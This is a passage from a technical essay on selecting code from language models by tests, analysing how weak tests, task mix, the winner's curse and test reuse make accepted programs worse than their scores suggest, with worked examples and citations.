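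Brown and colleagues found a very large gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers on MATH, a set of mathematics problems stated in words. As samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. These problems have no unit tests, so the researchers chose answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote cannot find a rare correct answer because few samples agree with it.

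To check whether lucky guesses explained part of the gap, Brown and colleagues read the working behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems. A correct answer with nonsensical working would be hard for any verifier to recognise, but the working was sound in over 90% of cases. A better verifier would therefore have sound working to detect, at least on that dataset.

For code, "Large Language Monkeys" counted every passing program as correct, so no gap could appear. This affects its comparison of weak and strong models. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an inexpensive open model, solved 29.6% of issues for a total of $10.80, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The weaker model's lead of about three percentage points could disappear if its passing patches were wrong somewhat more often than Claude's.

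### Why the wrong share rises over a mix of tasks

Over many tasks, the wrong share is the average of each task's wrong share, weighted by how often the system submits something on that task. With one attempt, a task's weight is its pass rate s, so tasks on which candidates pass easily dominate. With unlimited attempts, every task on which some candidate can pass has the same weight. Drawing more candidates therefore shifts weight from tasks with high pass rates to tasks with low ones. If the tasks with low pass rates also have higher wrong shares, the average rises even though no single task's wrong share changes.

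Stroebl and colleagues model two types of task, using values they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. A candidate has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. On both types, all correct programs and a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. The hard type is the task in the table above, with a wrong share of 63%. On an easy task, a = 0.87 and s = 0.9025, so the wrong share is 4%.

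| Attempts | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission | Wrong share | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 16% | 56% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 67% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 27% | 79% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 28% | 100% |

The system answers most easy tasks on the first attempt, so each failure is evidence that the task is hard. The next table shows this by tracking the tasks that still have no passing program.

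| Attempt | Tasks still without a passing program | Hard tasks among them | Wrong share of programs that pass on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | over 99% | 62% |

From the third attempt onwards, most of the programs that pass are wrong. The share of tasks with a correct submission still rises, from 56% to 72%, because the system keeps every program it has accepted.

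Real tasks vary in much the same way. On average, Llama 3 8B solves a MATH problem in 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar calculates 61% from the solve rates on the individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The wrong share must rise with more attempts if t and f are the same on every task and correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. Harder tasks then have both lower pass rates and higher wrong shares. But tests are stricter on some tasks than on others, which can change this result considerably. Suppose that in the two-type model, half of the tasks of each type have perfect tests and the other half have tests that half of all wrong programs pass. The average false acceptance rate is still a quarter. The wrong share again starts at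 16%, but it reaches only 20% at five attempts and then falls back to 18%, because the late answers now include many from hard tasks with perfect tests, where the system keeps sampling until it finds a correct program. If the tasks with low pass rates were mainly ones with strict tests, more sampling could lower the wrong share from the start.

So the mix of tasks can explain a rising share of wrong programs among those that pass the tests. Whether the share rises depends on which tasks have weak tests, and that has to be measured.

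### What a wrong submission costs

Whether extra attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose a correct submission scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and no submission scores 0. In the two-type model, going from one attempt to unlimited attempts adds 15.7 correct and 17.4 wrong submissions per 100 tasks. Unlimited sampling therefore beats a single attempt only if c is below 15.7/17.4, or about 0.9.

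A system can also stop somewhere in between. The first attempt is worth making if c is below 5.1, the second if c is below 1.4, and the third if c is below 0.7. Below about 0.6, even an attempt on a task known to be hard has a positive expected value, so the system has no reason to stop.

| Cost of a wrong submission | Best number of attempts | Average gain per task at that number | Average gain with unlimited attempts |
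|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1.55 |

These figures weight the two types by their original proportions of 58% and 42%. The formula for expected gain that Stroebl and colleagues print mistakenly counts earlier failures twice, because it calculates the chance of reaching an attempt from proportions already updated for those failures. This changes the size of each attempt's expected gain but not its sign, so the best number of attempts is the same. They report a best number of at most 3 for costs of 0.7, 1 and 2, which agrees with the calculation here.

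### The experiments on HumanEval+ and MBPP+

Stroebl and colleagues presented their experiments at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as visible tests, and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites as hidden tests. The models included CodeGen, Vicuna, Mistral, the Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and Command families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was the strongest. For HumanEval, they had at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from Command Light, which often failed to produce any that passed. For MBPP, they had at least 50 per task from each model.

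Besides the faulty MBPP tasks described earlier, the paper excluded 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks. According to the paper, including the 43 tasks made no significant difference.

The main result is a ceiling on what weaker models can achieve. With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy is the average, over tasks, of the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than this, the weaker model cannot match it. In the two-type model, the ceiling is 72%. In the experiments, weaker models had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and several of these ceilings were below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Some models had ceilings above that accuracy and could in principle match it.

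For the weakest models, the exact height of the ceiling is uncertain because no program passed on some tasks, so the share of passing programs that are correct could not be estimated there. Even with 1,000 programs per task, Command Light had no passing program on a substantial fraction of the HumanEval tasks. Stroebl and colleagues calculated an upper limit by assuming that any passing programs on such tasks would all be correct, and a lower limit by assuming that none would be.

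The ceiling also comes largely from the tasks with the poorest tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks than over the whole set. The two-type model therefore simplifies by using a uniform false acceptance rate of 25%.

Stroebl and colleagues put each task's 200 programs in a random order, submitted the first that passed the tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. The share of wrong submissions rose with the number of attempts. This result is strong evidence for the task-mix explanation. On any one task, the first passing program in a random order is a random draw from all the passing programs, so its chance of being wrong is the same at every attempt. The model and the tests also stay the same, so only the set of tasks that get an answer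 can change. The measured difficulty of the tasks also fits this explanation, since most were either very easy or very hard for a given model.

They then set the penalty for a wrong submission at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the gain from a correct one. With no penalty, extra attempts could only help. At a ratio of 4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At a high enough ratio, the best number was zero, meaning it was better not to use the language model at all. In the two-type model fitted to each generator, a ratio of 10 was high enough for almost all of them. Extra attempts made little difference for GPT-4o, presumably because its first attempt already solved most of the tasks it could solve.

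The share of wrong programs rose sharply over successive attempts with Llama 3.1 70B, but much more gradually with the Code Llama and Command families. The best number of attempts was also much higher for those families, especially when the penalty for a wrong submission was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference.

One possible reason is that false acceptance rates differ between models, and Iyengar finds lower rates for weaker ones. At Vicuna-7B's rate of 1.5%, it takes about 67 wrong programs on average before one passes, compared with about 3 at GPT-4o's 31%. A model whose wrong programs seldom pass will therefore add wrong submissions slowly over many attempts. The spread of task difficulty may also matter. If the chance of a correct program were spread evenly between 0 and 100% instead of clustering at two values, with a quarter of wrong programs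 still passing, the wrong share would rise from 20% to 28% instead of from 16% to 28%. The best number of attempts at a cost of 1 would be three or four instead of two. Both explanations are inferences from the formula, and neither paper tests them.

Stroebl and colleagues also examined a sample of ten accepted wrong programs and found logical errors, unhandled edge cases and slow code. For HumanEval/19, which asks for number words in sorted order, Code Llama 7B wrote a program that drops repeated words. Other faults are less clear. One solution to HumanEval/15 failed only because it ran out of time on large inputs. Some solutions to HumanEval/149 raised an error on an empty list where the reference solution returns an empty list, and the correct behavior is unclear from the task description. The measured share of wrong programs therefore includes some that a user might accept.

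Wrong programs that passed the tests also followed the prompt's instructions about naming style, line length or level of commenting less often than correct programs did. This held across models.

The newest models in these experiments date from 2024, and HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short exercises from 2021 that many models may have seen in training. Stroebl and colleagues didn't investigate whether this affected the results. The formula applies to any generator, but the ceilings and the best numbers of attempts may be quite different for current models on longer tasks.

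A repeat could use better materials. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench that appeared after the knowledge cutoff of the model it studies. Each problem has public tests for filtering and a larger set for judging correctness. The paper tests a training method, but the same setup would suit an experiment on the wrong share.

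### Contest problems

Iyengar extended part of this work to CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. Brown and colleagues had released 10,000 programs per problem from each of several models. Iyengar ran every distinct program from three of these models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma-7B) for 140 problems, 80,403 programs in all. Each problem's public tests served as the visible tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests.

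Among the three models tested on CodeContests, the stronger the model, the more often its wrong programs passed the public tests. The same pattern appeared on HumanEval and MBPP, where the correlation between a model's accuracy and its false acceptance rate was 0.97 across 17 models and 0.95 across 10, respectively. Those two results come from programs that Stroebl and colleagues had already released, so only CodeContests adds new data. With three models, the expected order would appear by chance one time in six. Like the HumanEval result, the CodeContests result concerns the false acceptance rate, so it doesn't test the ceiling.

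On most of the contest problems, no wrong program passed the public tests, while on a few problems many did. This is closer to the two-type model with uneven tests than to the original model. The main obstacle on CodeContests, however, was that none of the three models ever solved most of the problems.

Iyengar also used the data to test the success formula, estimating the spread of p and f from samples of 8 to 64 programs per problem and then predicting success at up to 8,192 programs. Averaged over those sample sizes, the predictions were off by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a power-law curve fitted to the same early results. On HumanEval, the errors were 1.7 and 2.1 points, so the improvement was modest in both cases. Extrapolating coverage instead, as if every passing program were correct, gave errors of 6 to 24 points with real verifiers.

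The full CodeContests tests are an imperfect standard of correctness. Brown and colleagues ran them on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one solution failed. Some problems allow several right answers but the tests accept only one, and some automatically generated inputs break the problem's rules. A correct program that passes the public tests but fails the full set is counted as a false acceptance, which makes f look too high. Tests can also pass wrong programs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program written for a problem about removing adjacent pairs of numbers from a list. It passed a benchmark's whole test suite but failed on a newly generated input.

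### Tests that reject correct programs

Stroebl and colleagues studied tests that correct programs always pass, so t was 1. They left open what happens with tests that a language model writes, which may also reject correct programs. If no wrong program ever passes, these rejections only mean more attempts, because the system can keep drawing until a correct program gets through. When some wrong programs pass, the rejections also lower the ceiling, since a/s = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)) falls as t falls. On the hard task from the worked example, tests that rejected half of the correct programs would raise the share of wrong programs among those that pass from 63% to 77%.

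An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, found 28 defects in the study's own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. The study treats the two errors as having separate effects: false rejections reduce credit, whereas false acceptances can limit what resampling achieves. False rejections do reduce credit on a single graded attempt, but under repeated sampling both errors affect the ceiling, which for a given p depends on the ratio t/f.

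*Veritas* (2026) compares tests written by AI agents with the official tests on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Depending on the system that wrote them, the generated tests accepted only 30% to 52% of the candidates that the official tests accept. They rejected 63% to 94% of candidates deliberately cut short or corrupted. Their more common error was thus false rejection, while the official tests err mostly by false acceptance.

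For the system *Veritas* is named after, the two figures were 45% and 89%. That makes t/f about 4, the same as in the two-type model, where correct programs always pass and a quarter of wrong ones do. Passing the generated tests would then be as strong evidence that a program is correct as passing the tests in that model, but getting a correct program through would take more than twice as many attempts. The comparison probably overstates how well the generated tests work, because a deliberately damaged program is likely to be easier to catch than one with a plausible mistake.

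### Why stronger models can have more false acceptances and fewer wrong submissions

The odds relation from earlier, turned upside down, gives the ratio of wrong to correct programs among those that pass:

(s − a)/a = (f/t) × (1 − p)/p

A stronger model has a higher false acceptance rate, f, but a lower ratio of wrong to correct programs, (1 − p)/p. The share of passing programs that are wrong falls if this ratio shrinks by a larger factor than f grows. From Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, f grows by a factor of about 21. Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker model writes 9 wrong programs for every correct one, so it is correct 10% of the time, and that correct programs always pass. The stronger model would then have to be correct more than 70% of the time for a smaller share of its passing programs to be wrong. If it were correct only 50% of the time, that share would be larger than the weaker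 model's.

Near misses are one possible reason why f rises with ability. Another is that a stronger model may stop making mistakes on tasks with good tests, leaving mostly mistakes on tasks with poor tests. This invented example isolates the second effect. Each model writes 100 programs for each of two tasks. The tests for task A catch every wrong program, and the tests for task B catch none.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
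|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs for task A, all caught | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong programs for task B, all accepted | 90 | 50 |
| False acceptance rate over both tasks | 50% | 83% |
| Correct programs accepted | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong share | 82% | 26% |

The false acceptance rate rises from 50% to 83% even though each task's tests are equally strict for both models. Iyengar found the same trend when calculating the rate task by task, which reduces this effect but may not remove it. A task on which a model makes no mistakes has no false acceptance rate and so is left out, and a strong model is likely to have many such tasks among those with good tests.

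Iyengar also checked 19 reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a pass or fail. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama 3.1 model more often than those from a smaller one. After Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A pass/fail test suite has no passing score to adjust.

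## The winner's curse when candidates are ranked by score

When a system ranks candidates by score, the highest score overestimates its candidate's quality on average, even if every score is a fair estimate on its own. This bias is called the winner's curse. It arises because a candidate can score well by being good or because the tests happened to suit it, and choosing the top score favours both kinds of candidate.

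### From oil leases to choosing among options

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, it first appeared in a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell. *Winner's Curse*, by Kagel and Levin, recounts that these three petroleum engineers claimed oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns year after year on offshore leases bought at auction. The oil under a tract was worth about the same to every bidder, but each bidder had to estimate how much there was. The company with the highest estimate tended to win, and that estimate tended to be too high even if the estimates were right on average. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, modeled this hypothesis mathematically and found that it held more generally than the engineers had claimed.

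Thaler (1988) describes a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. The average bid will probably be well below the coins' value, but the winning bid will probably be above it.

The same bias appears without rival bidders. In 1984, Harrison and March described "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a chosen option turns out to be worth and what the decision maker had estimated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect this surprise to be a disappointment. The same applies to choosing a program by its test score. The bidders all estimate the value of one tract, whereas the programs differ in quality, so the program with the highest score is usually both better and luckier than average.

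### Why the highest score is too high

Let q be a candidate's true pass rate, meaning the share of users' inputs on which it gives the right result, and let X be the share of tests it passes. If the tests are a random sample of users' inputs, X is an unbiased estimate of q. It may be too high or too low, but its average error is zero.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's score is nevertheless biased. Call the candidate with the highest score w and the candidate with the highest true pass rate b. Then

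X(w) − q(w) ≥ X(w) − q(b) ≥ X(b) − q(b)

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true pass rate than b, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than w. The right-hand side is the error in b's score. The choice of b doesn't depend on the tests, so this error averages zero. The error in the winner's score is never smaller than the error in b's, so its average is zero or more.

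The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution. It doesn't give the size of the bias, which depends on how much the candidates differ in true value. Smith and Winkler calculated the bias for options of equal value with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate was too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

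The bias is smaller when one option is clearly better, because luck then rarely decides the winner. *The Optimizer's Curse* gave wrong figures for this case because of a simulation error, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction still shows the bias shrinking as the gaps between options grow.

### An example with 16 programs

Suppose a generator produces 16 candidate programs whose true pass rates average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and we run each one on 25 random tests. We assume that the true pass rates and the errors in measuring them are normally distributed and all independent.

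At a true pass rate of 0.80, the variance of a score from 25 tests is 0.80 × 0.20 / 25 = 0.0064, which is a standard deviation of 0.08. Scores vary because of both luck and real differences, so their total variance is 0.0064 + 0.05² = 0.0089, a standard deviation of 0.094. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore about

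0.80 + 1.77 × 0.094 = 0.97

Real differences account for 0.0025 of the variance of 0.0089, or 28%. On average, the same fraction of the winner's lead is real, so its true pass rate is about

0.80 + 0.28 × 0.167 = 0.85

The winner appears to fail on 3% of inputs but actually fails on 15%. It is still a better choice than a randomly picked candidate, which would fail on 20%.

More tests per candidate make the scores more accurate and the choice better. With 100 tests each, the same calculation gives the top-scoring candidate a score of 0.91 and a true pass rate of 0.87. With 400 tests each, it gives 0.895 and 0.882.

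The normal distribution is only an approximation here, because no score can exceed 1. The next table instead uses true pass rates drawn from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and counts of passes out of 25.

| Candidates | Average best score | Winner's average true pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 6.5 points |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 10.3 points |
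| 100 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 13.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 14.3 points |

With 16 candidates, the gap is about 10 points instead of 12. Going from 16 to 1,000 candidates raises the winner's true pass rate by less than two points. By 1,000 candidates, the winner almost always passes all 25 tests, and the scores can't be used to tell which of the programs with full marks is best.

Independence is the less realistic assumption, because candidates for one task normally face the same tests. If those tests are easy, every score is too high, but no candidate gains an advantage. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time, and right on average, if they always match. In the example with 16 programs,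 if all candidates shared half of the error variance, the normal calculation would give a best score of 0.93 and a true pass rate of 0.86.

Without either assumption, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* that the winner's score is too high by at most s√(2 ln n) on average, where n is the number of candidates and s describes the size of the errors. An s of 0.1 is large enough for any score that averages 25 independent pass/fail results, which makes the limit 0.24 for 16 candidates and 0.37 for 1,000. The limit grows slowly, doubling only when n is raised to its fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536.

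Tian and colleagues were improving the software around AI agents, whose scores vary from run to run, so they could remove the bias from a chosen version's score by running it again. But a deterministic program will pass the same tests every time, so removing the bias from its score requires new tests.

### The top score level

A program that is right on 85% of inputs is still a wrong program. To find how often score-based selection submits a correct one, Iyengar groups candidates by score. Let R(b) be the chance that a candidate scores at level b or lower. The best of n candidates is at level b with chance R(b)^n − R(b−1)^n, since all n must score at b or lower and not all can score below it. With ties broken at random, the chance of a correct submission is

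success = sum over levels b of [R(b)^n − R(b−1)^n] × (share of candidates at level b that are correct)

As n grows, almost all the weight moves to the highest level that candidates ever reach. Iyengar uses this to prove that success tends to the fraction of candidates at that level that are correct.

If correct programs always pass every test, the top level contains exactly the programs that accept/reject selection would accept, so score-based selection gives the same result as accept/reject selection when there are enough candidates. Suppose the generator from the last example also writes a correct program 1% of the time. About 0.96% of its wrong programs pass all 25 tests, so correct programs make up about 51% of the top level. Score-based selection submits a correct program 14% of the time with 16 candidates, 44% with 100 and 51% with 1,000. The rate barely changes after that because at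 least one candidate is already almost certain to be in the top level.

When the generator can't write a correct program for a task, score-based selection always submits a wrong one, perhaps with a score of 24 out of 25, whereas accept/reject selection may submit nothing.

More candidates can also make the result worse if correct programs don't get the highest score. Suppose one of ten tests has a wrong expected answer. Ten percent of candidates are correct, and they pass the other nine tests. One candidate in 1,000 happens to contain the same mistake as the faulty test and passes all ten. The rest pass fewer than nine.

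| Candidates | Chance that the submitted program is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 0% |

The chance of a correct submission peaks at about 95% with 44 candidates. After that, more sampling mostly makes the rare mistake more likely to appear, so the chance of a correct submission on a single task falls. This cannot happen with accept/reject selection when the generator and tests are fixed. The example is invented, but the errors in HumanEval and CodeContests show that faulty tests are not rare.

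### The slope of the ROC curve near the origin

Dorner and colleagues reach the same limit through the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct candidates that pass against the share of wrong candidates that pass. The curve starts at the origin, where the passing score is so high that no candidate passes, and moves up and to the right as the passing score falls.

Near the origin, only candidates with the very highest scores pass. The slope there is the share of correct candidates that get such scores divided by the share of wrong candidates that do. Call it r. If a candidate is correct with chance p and the curve starts at the origin with a definite slope, the success of best-of-n tends to

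rp / (rp + 1 − p)

With p = 13%, the limit is 13% for a slope of 1, which is no better than a single attempt. It rises to 37% for a slope of 4 and 94% for a slope of 100. If some correct candidates score higher than any wrong one, the limit is 100%. For a test suite with a finite number of possible scores, r is the ratio of the two shares at the top level, so this agrees with Iyengar's result.

With two candidates, success depends only on p and the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a correct candidate outscores a wrong one, counting a tie as half. In the example with the faulty test, that chance is 99.9%, and going from one candidate to two nearly doubles success. But the slope of the curve at the origin is zero, so success eventually falls toward zero as n grows. A verifier can therefore perform very well in a small trial and still fail when selecting among many candidates.

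Dorner and colleagues also prove that more candidates can't reduce success on a task if the ROC curve is concave. A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. For test scores, this means a higher score is always at least as strong evidence of correctness as a lower one. The faulty test violates this condition because nine passes are stronger evidence of correctness than ten.

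The experiments used mathematics problems, with language models scoring the answers. On one grade-school problem, best-of-n had nearly the same accuracy with different verifiers when it chose among up to three answers, but the accuracies diverged when there were more. The theorem covers any score, including the number of tests passed, but the experiments don't show what ROC curves look like for real test suites.

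### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in systems that repeatedly choose the best-scoring candidate. Their candidates were instructions for a language model rather than programs. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The system scored these on the same n questions every round and replaced the current instruction if the best new one scored higher, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

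The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Another 600 questions per task, never used for selection, gave an estimate of each instruction's true accuracy.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main study. The study's greedy runs covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each combination and value of n. The final instruction's score was higher than its accuracy on the 600 other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The gap shrank by about 15 points in three of the four combinations and by 10.5 points in the fourth, Banking77, where the reduction just missed statistical significance.

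Some of the reported progress was therefore not real. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points over the run while true accuracy fell by 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On TREC, the smaller model's true accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 questions and by 24.2 with 256. A larger question set also led to better instructions for the larger model on TREC, but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

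In separate runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on the 600 questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new instructions were better than the current one. Having so few real improvements increases the bias among accepted candidates, because a harmful change is accepted only when measurement error makes it look better than it is. If a change is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the error, it looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain overstates its true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

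They also compared the size of the bias with theory. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the other candidates in its round was real, depending on the model and task. For changes accepted in the first round of the main study, the gain was overstated by an average of 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. The predictions were much less accurate for individual combinations of model and task. On Banking77, for instance, the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and the actual one was 12.9.

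### Stricter acceptance rules

One possible remedy for lucky scores is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three such rules with 16 and 64 questions. The first accepted a new instruction only if its improvement was statistically significant. The second used results from an earlier run to estimate how much of a measured gain was likely to be real. The third chose the best candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it beat the current instruction on the other half.

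None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the rule based on an earlier run ended 2.1 points lower in true accuracy and the rule that split the questions ended 1.6 points lower, but neither overall difference was statistically significant. The significance test did worst on TREC, where it ended 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger.

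Stricter rules also reject real improvements, and 16 questions are too few to tell most of them from luck. Hu and Tang suggest another reason, which is that greedy acceptance may already be cautious because, once a lucky instruction has won, the next candidate must beat its inflated score on the same questions. Consistent with this, later changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the theory predicts for fresh questions, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

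The bias in the reported gain was easier to correct. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed it on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. This correction doesn't change which instruction is selected.

Hu and Tang did not study code. Their arithmetic carries over most directly, because a program's score on a set of tests has the same kind of sampling error as an instruction's score on a set of questions. Their figure of 13 to 20 points does not carry over, since it depends on how much candidates differ, how many there are and how similar their mistakes are. The stricter rules that failed in their study may not fail for code. An instruction rarely gets every question right, so one mistake is weak evidence about its quality, whereas a single valid failed test proves that a program is wrong.

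### Using the same tests again and again

The winner's curse grows slowly with the number of candidates if a system draws them all before seeing any scores, but it can grow much faster if the system uses earlier scores to design later candidates. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, demonstrates this with a strategy that makes a useless entry look accurate.

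Suppose a contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses at a hidden list of 100 yes-or-no answers and sees the score of each. The best list will get about 62 or 63 right. The contestant can do better by flipping every answer in the lists that scored below half, then taking a majority vote across all the lists on each question. Each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it. The resulting list gets about 79 right, or about 94 if the contestant starts with 400 random lists. On new questions, this method would still be right only half the time.

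A coding system that revises programs after reading test results can learn from those results in the same way. It may learn faster, because a message that shows the failed input and the expected output contains more information than a score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy was a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. In *The Reusable Holdout*, published the same year, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed comparing results on training data with those on a reserved set. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst sees the reserved result with random noise added. Both methods let people use a test set many more times by revealing less about it.

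These results show what can happen, but ordinary reuse of a test set may do much less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old tests went with even larger improvements on the new ones. If overfitting to the old tests had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. The researchers concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

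Test set size explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 90% accuracy the standard deviation of a score is only 0.3 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only about one point above its true accuracy. With 16 questions, the standard deviation is 7.5 points, and the best of four such models would score nearly eight points above its true accuracy. The image benchmarks are therefore good evidence that heavy reuse of a large test set can be fairly harmless, but they provide little evidence about a program search that tries thousands of candidates on a few dozen tests.

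### Bad luck or a blind spot

The proof at the start of this section assumes that test scores are unbiased. Scores are biased if the tests leave out a kind of input that users supply. Suppose 40% of the lists that users give to the HumanEval/30 function contain decimals that the `int` program gets wrong. The program's true pass rate is then 60%, but it scores 100% on whole-number tests. Its score is 40 points too high even before selection, and increasing the number of whole-number tests from 25 to 2,500 would not reduce the error.

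A winner's score can differ from its true pass rate because of luck in which inputs the tests include, or because the tests differ systematically from real use. Selection can increase both effects, because it favours programs that were lucky and programs that fail on kinds of input the tests don't cover.

Suppose again that there are 16 programs, but that blind spots in the tests also raise or lower each program's expected score, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Under the normal approximation with 25 tests each, the winner's score is about 15 points too high, 11 from luck and 4 from blind spots. With an unlimited number of tests of the same kind, luck contributes nothing, but the contribution from blind spots rises to 6 points. It rises because more tests identify the program with the highest expected score more reliably, and that program is more likely to benefit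 from a blind spot.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses "winner's curse" for both effects. It studies rules for decisions such as which city each refugee should move to. Researchers often use the same statistical model to choose a rule and to predict how well it will work. A common safeguard is to split the data and fit a separate model for each step. This removes the bias in the prediction if the models' errors are pure noise, but not if both models make the same systematic mistake.

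To test this, Bastani and colleagues simulated a setting in which no rule could do better than random assignment. The usual method still gave estimated employment gains of about 60%. The simulation did not involve programs, but the same reasoning applies to hidden tests. If the hidden tests also leave out decimals, the `int` program will get a perfect score on them too.

Repeating a check doesn't help with a blind spot either. Iyengar proves that if a verifier always accepts or always rejects a given candidate, a majority vote over any number of repeated checks gives the same result as one check. Different verifiers can also share a blind spot. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

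New tests can separate the two causes. If a winner's score falls on new tests of the same kind, the original score was partly luck. If the score holds on those but falls on tests with other kinds of input, the original tests had a blind spot.

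## How Goodhart's law applies to test-based selection

Luck and blind spots are both covered by Goodhart's law, a common explanation for why a selected program or model turns out worse than expected from its score. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from the 1990s.

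Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a setting much like accept/reject selection, in which someone can observe only a proxy for their goal and accepts every case where the proxy reaches a threshold. For programs, the goal is correctness, the proxy is the result on the visible tests and the threshold is passing all of them. They define a Goodhart effect as a breakdown, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. Of the four forms they distinguish, selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms. The causal form requires someone to intervene in the system, and the adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals.

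### Regressional: selecting for noise

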